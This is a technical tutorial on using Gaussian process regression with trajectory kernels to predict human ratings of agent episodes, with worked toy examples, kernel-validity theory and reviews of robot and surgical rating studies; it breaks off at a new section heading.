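# Kernels for Scoring Whole Episodes with a Gaussian Process

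## How a Gaussian process scores an episode nobody has rated

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. For any input, it returns a best guess and a variance, which measures how far off the guess is likely to be. The theory goes back at least to Norbert Wiener and Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1940s, and geostatisticians call the method kriging, after the mining engineer D. G. Krige. It works on any kind of input, as long as someone can define how similar two inputs are. Here, each input is a recording of an agent's behaviour, and the unknown function gives a person's opinion of it.

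In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a program in a simulator, improves by trial and error. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run of the agent, recorded as a sequence of states and actions. The agent's policy is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each state. Usually a reward function assigns a number to every step, and the agent learns to achieve a high return, which is the sum of those numbers over an episode.

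For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that reward function. In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues instead had an expert rate some of a robot's episodes, reasoning that people can often judge an attempt at a task they could neither demonstrate nor reduce to a formula. A rating is a single number for a whole episode. It replaces the return, but it need not be a sum over steps. For example, an expert may forgive a clumsy start or mark down an entire run for one collision.

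A simulator can produce thousands of episodes, but each rating takes a person's attention. Ratings are also noisy. Participants in the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reported a low cognitive workload but varied a great deal from one to the next. A model therefore has to learn from a few imperfect ratings and score the remaining episodes. The reward predictor in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) does this for unseen segments of behaviour, using a loss function that assumes Gaussian error in the rating. A Gaussian process can make the same assumption, and it also gives a variance for each episode, so a user can tell which scores are well supported and which are guesses.

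### Scores as correlated random variables

A Gaussian process treats the score of every possible episode as a random variable, and any finite set of these variables has a joint Gaussian distribution. The process is determined by a mean function and a kernel. The mean function gives the expected score of an episode before any ratings are collected. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the scores of episodes x and x′. If k(x, x′) is large, a high rating for x is a reason to expect a high score for x′, whereas if it is zero, the rating carries no information about x′.

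The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), describes the kernel as defining nearness or similarity between inputs. Duvenaud's *The Kernel Cookbook* makes the stronger claim that the choice of kernel "determines almost all the generalization properties" of the model. This is hardly an exaggeration when only two or three episodes are rated and thousands are unrated.

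Four toy episodes are enough to do the arithmetic by hand. The agent moves along a line, and the record lists its position at each step, leaving out the actions.

| Episode | Positions | Rating | Description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 1, 2 | 8 | walks from 0 to 2 |
| D | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | sets out, then turns back |
| B | 0, 0, 1, 2 | none | A with a pause at the start |
| C | 2, 1, 0 | none | A reversed |

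The most widely used kernel is the squared exponential. It works on numbers, so the designer first has to turn each episode into a number. Let φ(x) be the final position of episode x: 2 for A and B, 0 for C and D. The kernel is then

k(x, x′) = σ² exp( −(φ(x) − φ(x′))² / 2ℓ² )

The signal variance σ² sets how widely scores spread around the prior mean. The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two final positions can be while the score at one still helps predict the score at the other. The noise variance s² describes how much a rating tends to differ from the expert's underlying opinion. The example here uses a prior mean of 5, σ² = 9, s² = 1 and ℓ = 1, which are chosen for convenience. In practice one would fit these values to the ratings.

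### One prediction in full

The rated scores and the unrated score are jointly Gaussian, so prediction amounts to conditioning a Gaussian distribution on the part that the expert has supplied. Write y for the list of ratings, m for the prior mean, K for the matrix of kernel values among the rated episodes, and **k** for the list of kernel values between the new episode x and each rated one. Adding independent Gaussian noise to the ratings adds s² to each diagonal entry of K. The prediction then takes three lines:

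w = (K + s²I)⁻¹ **k**

mean = m + w · (y − m)

variance = k(x, x) − w · **k**

Here I is the identity matrix, and w holds one weight for each rated episode. The textbook's chapter *Regression* gives the same formulas with w written out in full.

For B, start with the kernel values. B and A both end at 2, so k(B, A) = 9. B and D end two units apart, so k(B, D) = 9 exp(−2) = 1.218. A and D are also two units apart, so the matrix K + s²I has 10 on the diagonal and 1.218 off it. Solving for the weights gives 0.8985 on A and 0.0124 on D. A's rating lies 3 above the prior mean and D's lies 3 below, so

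mean = 5 + 0.8985 × 3 − 0.0124 × 3 = 7.66

variance = 9 − 0.8985 × 9 − 0.0124 × 1.218 = 0.90

B therefore gets a score of about 7.7 with a standard deviation of 0.95. C ends where D ended, so the two weights swap and C gets a score of about 2.3 with the same standard deviation.

B's score of 7.66 is lower than A's rating of 8, even though the kernel treats the two episodes as identical, because the model attributes part of A's rating above the prior mean to noise. It would give A the same score of 7.66. *Gaussian Processes*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press textbook on Bayesian optimisation, gives a simple way to interpret a prediction based on a single rating. Let ρ be the correlation between that rating and the unknown score, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which the rating differs from its prior mean. The prediction then moves by σρz, and its standard deviation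 shrinks from σ to σ√(1 − ρ²). With A as the only rated episode, ρ and z both happen to equal 0.949, which puts B at 7.70 with a standard deviation of 0.95. The prediction for B therefore comes almost entirely from A, and D changes it by only a few hundredths of a point.

Now take an episode that ends at position 5. Its covariance with A is 9 exp(−4.5), or about 0.1, and its covariance with D is practically zero. The prediction is 5.03 with a standard deviation of 3.00, almost the same as the prior. A scorer should behave this way when an episode is unfamiliar, but "unfamiliar" here means only that the kernel places the episode far from the rated ones.

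The variance depends on which episodes the expert has rated and how the kernel relates them to the new one, but not on the ratings themselves, y, so we can compute it before the expert answers. If the expert had given A a 3 instead of an 8, B's predicted score would have changed, but its standard deviation would still be 0.95, provided the kernel settings stayed the same. This standard deviation describes uncertainty about the expert's underlying opinion of B. Predicting the rating the expert would write down requires adding the noise variance, which raises the standard deviation to about 1.4.

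### When a similarity measure is a kernel

It is tempting to write down any sensible-looking measure of similarity and put it into these formulas. Suppose a designer finds the squared exponential fussy and prefers a simple rule: two episodes have covariance 9 if they end within one unit of each other, and 0 otherwise. A and D are then unrelated. An episode that ends at 1, however, is similar to both. The matrix K + s²I has 10 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so A and D each get a weight of 0.9, and the variance for the new episode is

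9 − 0.9 × 9 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.2

No random variable has a negative variance. The rule implies that the new episode's score is perfectly correlated with both A's and D's while A's and D's are uncorrelated with each other, which is impossible for any three random variables.

The condition that excludes such cases is positive semidefiniteness. Take any finite set of episodes x₁, …, xₙ and any real weights c₁, …, cₙ. The weighted sum of their scores has variance

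Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and this must never be negative. Under the designer's rule, the score of an episode ending at 0, minus that of one ending at 1, plus that of one ending at 2, has "variance" 9 × (3 − 4) = −9. An equivalent test is that every matrix of kernel values has only non-negative eigenvalues. Cuturi (2009), in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning*, treats this condition as the thing that separates a kernel from a general measure of similarity. Kernel methods see the data only through the matrix of similarities, so if the matrix is not a possible covariance matrix, nothing later in the calculation puts it right.

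This fault is easy to miss. The matrix for A and D alone, with 9 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, is valid, and the fault appears only when a third episode is added. Rating noise can also hide it, because adding s² to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue by s² and may make a negative one positive. A numerical check on the rated episodes is worth running, but passing it shows only that the kernel is valid for those episodes. A kernel proved valid for every set of episodes is therefore preferable.

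Some plausible candidates have no such proof. Rasmussen and Williams mention the "sigmoid" kernel, tanh(a + b x·x′), which has been proposed from time to time but is never positive semidefinite. They also warn that a squared exponential is not in general a valid kernel if its length-scale varies freely from one input to another. A designer who wants a short length-scale near a goal and a long one elsewhere can use a modified formula with an extra factor in front, which is valid.

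The sum of two valid kernels is a valid kernel, and so is their product. A designer can therefore add a kernel on final position to a kernel on the number of steps, or multiply them, without having to prove that the result is valid. Multiplying them makes episodes count as similar only when they agree on both.

### From a distance to a kernel

It is often easier to define a distance between whole episodes than a similarity. The distance could be the number of steps that differ, or how far one path has to bend to match another. The usual way to turn a distance d into a kernel is exponential decay, using either exp(−d/ℓ) or, by analogy with the squared exponential, exp(−d²/2ℓ²). Only some distances give a valid kernel, and Isaac Schoenberg characterized them in a theorem from the 1930s.

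Feragen, Lauze and Hauberg (2014), in *Geodesic Exponential Kernels*, state it as follows. Let ψ be a symmetric function of two inputs that is zero whenever the inputs are the same. Then exp(−λψ) is positive semidefinite for every λ ≥ 0 exactly when ψ is conditionally negative definite (CND). This means that

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0 whenever the weights c₁, …, cₙ sum to zero.

Squared straight-line distance passes the test. |xᵢ − xⱼ|² expands into |xᵢ|² + |xⱼ|² − 2xᵢ·xⱼ. Because the weights sum to zero, the two squared terms vanish from the weighted sum, leaving −2|Σ cᵢxᵢ|², which cannot be positive. The squared exponential therefore works on final positions and on any other list of numerical features.

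The kernel exp(−d/ℓ) requires the distance d to be CND, while exp(−d²/2ℓ²) requires d² to be CND, which is a stricter condition. Feragen and colleagues report that, for distance along the surface of a sphere, exp(−d/ℓ) is valid for every length-scale but exp(−d²/2ℓ²) is not. They prove that in a curved space of any dimension, the squared version fails for some length-scale.

Distances between sequences are often not conditionally negative definite (CND). One example is the edit distance, which is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Take five episodes on the line, (0, 1), (1, 0), (0), (1, 1) and D, which is (0, 1, 0). Both (0, 1) and (1, 0) are one edit away from each of the other three, and every remaining pair is two edits apart. If (0, 1) and (1, 0) each get a weight of 3 and the others each get −2, the weights sum to zero. The double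 sum of the distances, each multiplied by its pair's two weights, is then 36 + 48 − 72 = +12. A CND distance can't give a positive sum, so the edit distance is not CND.

On these five episodes, exp(−d/ℓ) is a valid kernel at ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 2, but it stops being valid once ℓ passes about 2.9. At ℓ = 4, with signal variance 9, it gives the weighted sum of scores an impossible variance of −5.4. *Kernel Methods on Riemannian Manifolds with Gaussian RBF Kernels* (2014) includes a result that explains why the failure occurs at long length-scales. If exp(−γf) is valid for every γ in some small interval just above zero, it is valid for every positive γ. Here γ is 1/ℓ, so a distance that is not CND must fail at some length-scales above any given limit. Passing a test at short length-scales therefore doesn't show that the kernel is valid at longer ones. Feragen and colleagues point out that if even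 one length-scale is invalid, the length-scale cannot be learned from data, because the search may reach an invalid value.

Noack, Alghalayini and Risser (2026), in *A General Kernel Framework for Non-CND Distance Measures*, list several popular measures with this defect, including edit distances, shortest paths in a graph and most forms of the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions. They avoid the defect by mapping each input to a list of numbers and applying a kernel to the lists. If φ is any such map and h is any valid kernel on the lists, then h(φ(x), φ(x′)) is a valid kernel on the inputs, because φ turns any set of episodes into a set of lists, on which h is already valid. "Final position" is such a map, so the kernel that scored B and C needed no further proof.

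A distance can be made into a valid kernel in the same way. We pick some reference episodes, called landmarks, describe every episode by its distances to them, and apply a squared exponential to those descriptions. If A and D are the landmarks and we use edit distance, A becomes (0, 1), B becomes (1, 2), C becomes (2, 1) and D becomes (1, 0). The distance doesn't have to be symmetric. A few landmarks may not capture differences that matter, but using many makes the descriptions so long that all pairs of episodes look about equally far apart.

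Noack and colleagues use every training input as a landmark and replace each distance with a bump function that drops to exactly zero beyond a chosen radius, so most entries in each description are zero. In their tests on curved surfaces and probability distributions, this matched or beat methods built for those inputs. But any two episodes outside the radius of every rated one get the same all-zero description, so the kernel can't distinguish them, however different they are. Anyone choosing which unfamiliar episodes to look at next would have to allow for this.

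### Why C scored low

Validity is a weak requirement. The kernel on final position meets it, yet gave C a score of 2.3, even though C spent its first step at the place where A earned an 8. The expert has never seen C. Its score is low only because the designer chose to describe episodes by where they end, and C ends where D ended. Changing φ while keeping the ratings and all other settings fixed gives the following.

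| Feature φ | Score of B (standard deviation) | Score of C (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final position | 7.7 (0.95) | 2.3 (0.95) |
| Highest position reached | 7.3 (0.93) | 7.3 (0.93) |
| Starting position | 5.0 (0.69) | 5.0 (2.97) |

C's predicted score moves from 2.3 to 7.3, with a standard deviation under one point both times. The variance accounts for noise in the ratings and a shortage of rated episodes nearby, but not for the chance that the designer picked the wrong feature. The problem is clearer with a kernel that compares starting positions. A and D both start at 0, so this kernel treats their ratings of 8 and 2 as noisy measurements of the same score and averages them. B also starts at 0, so it gets an uninformative 5 with the smallest standard deviation in the table.

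Choosing a kernel for episodes therefore means answering some questions about the expert, and it is better to do so deliberately. One question is whether order matters to them. A and C pass through the same three positions in opposite directions, so they must get the same score under a kernel that only counts visits to positions. That may be right for an expert who cares about where the agent spends its time, but wrong for one who cares about progress. *Kernels for sequentially ordered data* (Király and Oberhauser, 2016) recommends keeping a summary that ignores order as a baseline in any case, since only a comparison with it can show whether the ordering was informative.

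B makes the same movement as A but pauses for a step, so the two differ in both speed and length. The expert may want to penalise the pause if it was hesitation, but the episodes should count as identical if it was a delay in the recording. The extra step also leaves one of B's positions without a partner in a step-by-step comparison, and any total taken over steps grows with the number of steps. The starting point matters too. The episode (5, 6, 7) makes the same movement as A from a different place, yet it counts as wholly unfamiliar under the kernel on final position.

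Rare events are the hardest to handle. If a robot knocks over a glass in one step out of a thousand, a summary that averages over the episode changes by a tenth of a per cent, but the rating may fall from 8 to 2.

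## Rating robot episodes and regressing on hand-chosen features

Collecting a rating is fairly simple, since a person only has to watch an episode and give it a number. Daniel and colleagues had their expert mark a point on a vertical bar on a screen. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, asked people who had just taken a water bottle from a robot arm to score the handover from 1 to 10. Surgical trainers fill in longer forms. Zia and Essa (2017), in *Automated Surgical Skill Assessment in RMIS Training*, used JIGSAWS, a public set of recordings in which eight surgeons practise suturing, knot tying and needle passing with a da Vinci surgical robot. An expert watched the videos and scored each one from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as respect for tissue, and the six scores add up to the overall rating.

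The Gaussian noise term assumes that errors in the ratings are independent and have the same variance for every episode. Real ratings violate this assumption in several ways.

### Scale, drift and disagreement between raters

An expert's choice of rating scale matters little if the expert keeps to it. Olsthoorn (2017), in *Segmented active reward learning*, a master's thesis from Delft, let the rater choose any scale because the learning algorithm used only the relative differences between scores. Changing scales can cause problems, however. Olsthoorn also tried rating separate parts of an episode, and points out that if one part gets ratings from 1 to 100 and another from 1 to 5, the robot will learn only the first.

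An expert's rating scale can also drift during a session. The agent performs badly early in training, and an expert who gives a 9 to the first half-decent attempt has no room left for better ones. If the expert's standards rise as the agent improves, the two changes partly cancel in the ratings, and we can't separate them from the ratings alone. Olsthoorn's rating window showed earlier rated episodes behind the new one, so the rater could compare them. The expert can also rate an early episode again late in the session, which takes one query and measures the drift directly, apart from noise.

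Some ratings aren't honest reports. Olsthoorn, who did the rating in the thesis, noticed that exaggerating the score of an episode that happened to hit the target very accurately created a "spike" in the model and pulled the robot towards an accurate solution. This may be good teaching, but a Gaussian process with a long length-scale would smooth the spike away as if it were an error.

When several people share the work, one may simply be more generous than another. The natural fix is to give each rater r a personal offset b_r:

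rating = f(x) + b_r + noise

If the offsets have variance σ_b², two ratings by the same person have an extra covariance of σ_b², unlike two ratings by different people. In the toy example, with the kernel on final position and an offset standard deviation of 2, if one person gave A its 8 and D its 2, B's predicted lead over C is 5.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The offset cancels because it raises or lowers both ratings equally. If different people gave those two ratings, the predicted lead falls to 3.7 and its standard deviation rises to 2.5, because part of the difference between A and D may come from one rater being more generous than the other.

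Each rater should see some good episodes and some bad ones. *Objective evaluation of laparoscopic surgical skills in wet lab training* had two experts assess the recordings and averaged their scores. When both experts rate every recording, their offsets shift all the averages by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. The model can also account for drift in a rater's scores if the offset varies with the time of the rating and has its own kernel.

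### Gaussian noise or ordered categories

Ratings on a ten-point scale can't exceed 10, but the Gaussian noise term allows higher values. It also treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 9 to 10.

An ordinal likelihood drops both assumptions. It treats the rating as a category, and supposes that the expert has a noisy impression of the episode and reports the category into which the impression falls. With thresholds t₁ < t₂ < … < t₉ between the ten categories, the probability of rating j is

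P(rating = j | f) = Φ((tⱼ − f)/s) − Φ((tⱼ₋₁ − f)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, t₀ is minus infinity and t₁₀ is plus infinity. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced, so the model can represent an expert who hands out 7s freely and almost never gives a 10.

The two models often agree. Suppose A is the only rated episode, the prior is the same as before (mean 5, variance 9), s² = 1, and the thresholds are halfway between the whole numbers.

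| Rating given to A | Score of A, Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | Score of A, ordinal (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 7.7 (0.95) | 7.7 (0.98) |
| 10 | 9.5 (0.95) | 10.3 (1.47) |

The two models give almost the same result for a rating of 8. But the ordinal model treats a 10 as "at least this good", which raises both the score and its uncertainty.

The ordinal model has drawbacks. Its posterior is no longer Gaussian, so we have to replace the three-line prediction formula with an approximation. We also need values for the nine thresholds, which is a lot to estimate from a dozen ratings. Finally, as the table shows, the variance depends on the expert's answers, so we can no longer compute it in advance.

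Gaussian noise is the sensible default when ratings are few and given on a fine-grained bar, and Daniel and colleagues used it. Kupcsik and colleagues also used it for their 1-to-10 scale, where the case for it is weaker. They noticed that people mostly gave a number when a handover was very good or very bad, and those ratings lie near the ends of the scale, where the Gaussian model fits worst.

### Numbers or comparisons

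Daniel and colleagues prefer numerical ratings to asking the expert which of two episodes is better, because a comparison yields only one bit of information. They concede that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones. But they cite a 1956 review by the psychologist George Miller, who concluded that people can transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varies in one dimension, enough to tell roughly 3 to 15 levels apart. They also cite an experiment in which people did slightly better when rating on a scale than when choosing among fixed categories, though the difference was not significant. Ratings also let the expert say that one episode is *much* better than another.

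Miller's figures don't come from people watching robots, so they support the argument only loosely. The toy episodes allow a more direct calculation. Suppose the expert's impression of each episode has an error with standard deviation 1, whether the expert then writes down two numbers or just names the better episode. The difference between the two ratings carries 1.57 bits about the true gap between A and D. A comparison keeps only the sign of that difference, and carries about 0.65 bits. What each kind of answer implies for the unrated episodes looks like this:

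| What the experts said about A and D | Expected lead of B over C | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person rated them 8 and 2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Two people, one episode each, rated them 8 and 2 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| One person said that A is better | 3.0 | 2.6 |

One comparison here gives about as much information as two ratings from two people whose offsets vary by 2 points. With a single steady rater, rating errors would have to be about 2.3 times as large as comparison errors for the information to be equal.

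The choice between ratings and comparisons depends mainly on how much worse people are at rating, which is an empirical question. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, think rating may be infeasible in many applications because people find it hard to assign reward values. Kupcsik and colleagues take a middle position. They say that ratings carry more information, that comparisons are usually easier, and that a model can use both.

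### Reaching and grasping

Daniel and colleagues built the standard example of the rating approach. They reduce each episode to a few outcome features, such as the smallest distance to a goal or the total energy consumed, and assume the rating depends on nothing else. They use a squared exponential kernel on those features. The prior mean is zero, and an optimiser picks the length-scale, signal variance and noise variance from the ratings. The robot runs a batch of episodes, the Gaussian process scores them, a selection rule picks any worth showing to the expert, and the policy learner updates on the mean scores.

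The first test was a simulated arm with five joints that had to reach a target. Each joint's motion had 20 adjustable weights, so the policy had 100 parameters. The true reward was 1000 − 100 × (distance between hand and target). To make the problem harder, the test used joint angles instead of hand position to describe episodes, so the Gaussian process had to learn how five angles determine the hand's position as well as how good that position is.

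In most runs, a program replaced the human expert. It returned the true reward plus random noise with a standard deviation of 20, equivalent to misjudging the distance by a fifth of a unit. When a human rated the episodes instead, the robot learned at a similar pace. This test matters because the program's errors exactly match the Gaussian process's assumptions, with no drift over time and no personal rating scale. However, the test covered only one simple task, in which the quality of an episode depends on a single visible distance.

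A Gaussian process can also predict the rating directly from the 100 policy parameters, without the features, and pick the next parameters to try. This is ordinary Bayesian optimisation. When tried, it didn't find a good solution within 50 queries, and the feature-based method was significantly better by then.

One possible reason is that distances between settings vary relatively little when there are many parameters. If two settings of 100 parameters are drawn at random, each parameter from a standard normal distribution, the squared distance between them averages 200 with a standard deviation of 28. Nearly every pair is therefore about equally far apart, and the kernel has little information about which settings are similar. With five features drawn the same way, the average is 10 and the standard deviation 6.3, so some pairs are close.

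The other comparison was with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The task was to steer the arm through one or two given points, and the demonstrations passed within 0.1 units of them. After 20 ratings or 20 demonstrations, ratings gave slightly better results on both versions (about 999 against 984 with one point, and 999 against 996 with two). Demonstrations show the robot where to go, while ratings only evaluate movements it has already made, and with only five of each, demonstrations did better on the two-point task (994 against 971).

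The real-robot experiment used a five-fingered hand with 15 joints, mounted on a robot arm. The robot had to pick up a 350-gram cardboard box filled with metal bars, with no camera and no information about the object. The features were the sizes of the fingertip forces, calculated from the joint torques. The expert rated grasps between −1000 and 1000. Each of three trials consisted of 150 episodes.

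The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the best trial, the expert rated 4 per cent of the episodes. Olsthoorn's thesis reports roughly 1,000 expert evaluations for this experiment, which doesn't match the numbers in the original paper. To measure progress, the researchers graded grasps separately: −1 if the box stayed down or slipped when nudged, 0 if the grasp was stable but turned the box, and 1 if it was stable and kept the box's orientation.

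The third trial needed the most ratings because the end joint of the thumb broke after about 80 episodes. The old grasp stopped working and performance dropped. As the robot tried other grasps, it produced combinations of fingertip forces unlike any that the expert had rated. The predicted variance was high for these combinations, so the system requested more ratings and then learned a different grasp. It could adapt without any information about the break because the failure happened to show up in the features.

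Daniel and colleagues also wrote a reward function by hand, which aimed for a certain total force over all the fingers. With this function, the robot learned to pick up the box reliably in two trials, and in the third it succeeded in 10 of the last 15 grasps, but it didn't keep the box's orientation. It did learn to keep the orientation from the expert's ratings, even though no feature measures orientation. Presumably the grasps that kept the box level had a recognisable pattern of forces across the fingers, which a total can't capture. The researchers call their hand-coded function naive, so the experiment doesn't compare the ratings with the best reward function a careful engineer could write.

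Finally, they gave the robot a wooden pestle, kept the ratings from the first box trial and added no new ones. The robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably. The pestle needed different joint positions, but similar fingertip forces still indicated a good grasp, so the old ratings applied. This was a single trial, and the pestle's dimensions were similar to the box's.

*Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, the 2015 journal version by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, adds that the human experts were the authors themselves. They knew which features the model used and would have found it hard not to rate with them in mind. The paper leaves to future work how well non-experts would do and how different kernels would affect learning. All the results above use the squared exponential kernel, so they don't show that it was a good choice.

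The journal version does say more about the kernel's settings. It gives each feature its own length-scale:

k(x, x′) = σ² exp( −Σᵢ (φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x′))² / 2ℓᵢ² )

If the ratings don't vary with feature i, the fit can make ℓᵢ very long, so that the feature has almost no effect on the prediction. This is called automatic relevance determination. It lets a designer include a few doubtful features, although six ratings provide little information about five length-scales.

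### Learning from comparisons, and from both

Bıyık and colleagues keep the features and the Gaussian process, but ask only for comparisons. The probability that the expert prefers x to x′ is

Φ( (f(x) − f(x′)) / √2σ )

where σ is the noise in each judgement. Adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can never fix the overall level. They settle it by choosing an arbitrary reference point x̄ and declaring its score to be zero. This changes the kernel to

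k(x, x′) = exp(−θ|x − x′|²) − exp(−θ|x − x̄|² − θ|x′ − x̄|²)

where x, x′ and x̄ now stand for lists of features. It's the same calculation as the variance formula in the previous section, applied to a noiseless rating of 0 at x̄, so the result is still a valid kernel. As with the ordinal likelihood, the posterior isn't Gaussian. They replace it with a Gaussian centred on its peak, a method known as the Laplace approximation.

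In a user study, ten people taught a mobile robot a kind of mini-golf with eight targets. The features were the speed and angle of the shot. Each person answered 15 comparisons for each of three methods, and another 5 random ones as a test. A Gaussian process with carefully chosen questions predicted 74 per cent of the test answers. A linear reward function, also with chosen questions, and a Gaussian process with random questions each predicted 62 per cent. The participants then watched the shot that each method rated best and scored it from 1 to 9. The average score was 6.9 for the Gaussian process with chosen questions, 3.4 for the linear function and 5.1 for the Gaussian process with random questions.

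The linear model did badly because a reward that is linear in speed and angle always has its maximum at an extreme, so the model can't rate a moderate shot highest when the target is in the middle. In simulation, the Gaussian process also did better when the true reward was quadratic, and it could match the linear model when the true reward was linear.

The study doesn't show that people find comparisons easier than ratings, because no participants taught the robot with ratings. Each participant also began by giving the eight targets distinct scores from 2 to 9, so they had a numerical reward in mind before the first question. The researchers used a nine-point scale to judge the final shots, which is a little awkward for the case against ratings.

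Kupcsik and colleagues use both comparisons and ratings. Each comparison contributes the same kind of term as above, each rating contributes a Gaussian term, and the two have separate noise settings. Finding the most probable scores is a convex problem, so a numerical search can't get stuck in a local optimum that isn't the global one. With ratings alone, the method reduces to ordinary Gaussian process regression. Fitting both noise settings to answers from the same people could show how much more reliable their comparisons are than their ratings.

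Their kernel, however, compares only seven controller settings, such as the stiffness of the arm, and the speed of the person's hand, not what happened in the handover. If the bottle slips in one of two handovers with the same settings and hand speed, the model gives both the same score. That suits their goal of finding settings that are good on average, but it wouldn't work for scoring recorded episodes.

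The robot collected feedback on 40 handovers before its first update and 10 before each later one. Over five repetitions, the average score rose from 6.8 to about 8. Those scores are the model's own estimates, based on a small number of people. The physical changes are easier to trust. The learned controller was less stiff in rotation, which helped the bottle turn with the person's hand, and it put less force on the person in fast handovers.

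### Rating parts of an episode

It is hard to tell from a single rating of a whole episode which part was good. Olsthoorn tested two ways to address this on a simulated two-joint arm. Both divide each episode into four equal stretches of time and describe each stretch by the two coordinates of the hand's average position. In one version, the expert rates whole episodes and a single Gaussian process takes all eight coordinates as input. In the other, the expert rates individual stretches, each stretch has its own Gaussian process, and the episode's score is the sum of their outputs.

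In the easy task, the robot's hand had to pass through a given point at a given time. In the harder task, it also had to follow a straight line at the end. The table shows how far the hand missed the point and how many ratings it took to reach that accuracy. The rows for the programmed rater are averages over repeated runs. Each human row is a single run rated by the author, and according to the thesis, the human runs on the harder task went unusually well.

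| Task and rater | Whole-episode ratings | Ratings of parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point, programmed | 1.5 cm, 21 ratings | 2.3 cm, 40 ratings |
| Point, human | 0.9 cm, 25 ratings | 0.7 cm, 42 ratings |
| Point and line, programmed | 4.2 cm, 45 ratings | 2.0 cm, 52 ratings |
| Point and line, human | 0.6 cm, 41 ratings | 1.7 cm, 38 ratings |

Rating the parts of an episode separately is not clearly better than rating the whole episode. It needs 32 ratings to start, eight for each part. On the harder task with the programmed rater, it halved the distance by which the hand missed the point, but the hand followed the line less closely. It made rating easier for the human expert, who could think about one goal at a time, but it also created the problem of keeping the scales consistent across parts.

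The thesis didn't test an option in between, which is to assume that the parts contribute separately but still ask only for whole-episode ratings. This is possible because a sum of four independent Gaussian processes is itself a Gaussian process, whose kernel is the sum of the four kernels. The assumption would be wrong for an expert who marks down an entire run for one collision.

The most useful result came from adding features, which helps only if the expert's ratings reflect them. Average position can't distinguish a hand that stays on the line from one that wobbles around it, so Olsthoorn added the variance of the position in each stretch. With the programmed rater, this cut the error on the line by about two thirds for whole-episode ratings and by nearly nine tenths for ratings of parts. With the human rater, the error went up for both kinds of rating. The model could now reward steadiness,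 but the rater found it counterintuitive to give credit to a hand that moved steadily at the wrong height.

### Surgeons' skill scores

The largest body of work on predicting experts' ratings from robot motion comes from surgery, where a person controls the robot. Zia and Essa used support vector regression, a kernel method that predicts a number without a variance. Their kernel was linear, so the similarity between two recordings was the dot product of their feature lists. The features included the 50 lowest-frequency components of each recording's 76 motion channels and a measure of how predictable the motion was, on the theory that experts move more smoothly than beginners.

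They tested the predictions in two ways. In the first test, the recordings came from surgeons whose other attempts were in the training data. The best combination of features reached an average rank correlation of 0.61 with the expert's overall ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the second, they held out all the recordings of one surgeon at a time, and the best correlation fell to 0.41. The drop could be much larger for a single type of feature. One set of frequency features scored 0.68 on suturing in the first test and 0.08 in the second.

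They attribute the drop to having less training data. Another likely cause is that the features identify the surgeon. If a surgeon's attempts all look alike and get similar ratings, a model can predict those ratings well by recognising the surgeon, but this doesn't help with surgeons who weren't in the training data. The same can happen with a robot when rated and unrated episodes come from the same policy.

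*Systematic review of machine learning applications using nonoptical motion tracking in surgery* found that many studies labelled skill by hours of practice, years of experience or job title instead of a rating. Some "novices" whom the models had classed as experts turned out to have expert skills, so their labels were wrong.

Recent work has mostly moved away from small sets of features. *SurgFusion-Net* (2026) describes a shift from hand-made motion features to neural networks, and combines several kinds of video data. *Model selection and real-time skill assessment for suturing in robotic surgery* (2026) predicts continuous skill scores while the surgeon is still working, and examines the limitations of the expert labels. Hand-chosen measurements are still used where people want to interpret the result. *Association Between Video-Derived Digital Operative Metrics and GEARS Scores in Robotic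 Surgery* relates experts' scores to measurements such as how often the surgeon uses the camera. Its model accounts for about half the variation in the scores, but only on the data used to fit it. *Video-based Surgical Skill Assessment Using Dynamics-and-Uncertainty-Aware Tree-based Gaussian Process Classifier* (2026) uses Gaussian processes to sort surgeons into skill classes, but doesn't predict a score.

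### What hand-chosen features cannot see

The kernel on starting position gave A and D the same score because it didn't distinguish them, and any set of hand-chosen features can fail in the same way. For example, if no feature records whether the robot knocks over a glass, ten clean runs rated 8 and ten runs that break the glass rated 2 could all have the same features. With the toy settings, the model would then predict 5.0 for both kinds of run, with a standard deviation of 0.22. More ratings would shrink the standard deviation further, but the two predictions would still be equal.

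Fitting the noise variance to these ratings, instead of fixing it at 1, gives a value of about 9, which makes the expert look erratic. A quick check is to have the expert rate a few episodes twice, without being told which ones are repeats. If the repeat ratings agree closely but the fitted noise is large, the expert is probably responding to something the features leave out.

Olsthoorn encountered a milder case, in which the arm learned to approach its target point from above, although an approach from below would have been more elegant. The model's only inputs were average positions, so the rater could not teach it to distinguish the two approaches.

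Leaving information out of the features is sometimes useful. The box ratings carried over to the pestle because fingertip forces don't capture an object's shape, but they also miss what the arm brushed against on its way to the object.

Adding features is the obvious remedy, and designers do it as problems turn up. When the grasping team moved on to swinging up a real pendulum, they added an energy feature to separate runs that built up momentum from runs that tried to swing straight up. This works if the designer can guess in advance what the expert will care about. A designer could instead use the whole recorded episode as the features, but Bıyık and colleagues consider that unrealistic in most cases because there would be far too many.

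## Comparing episodes by the states they visit

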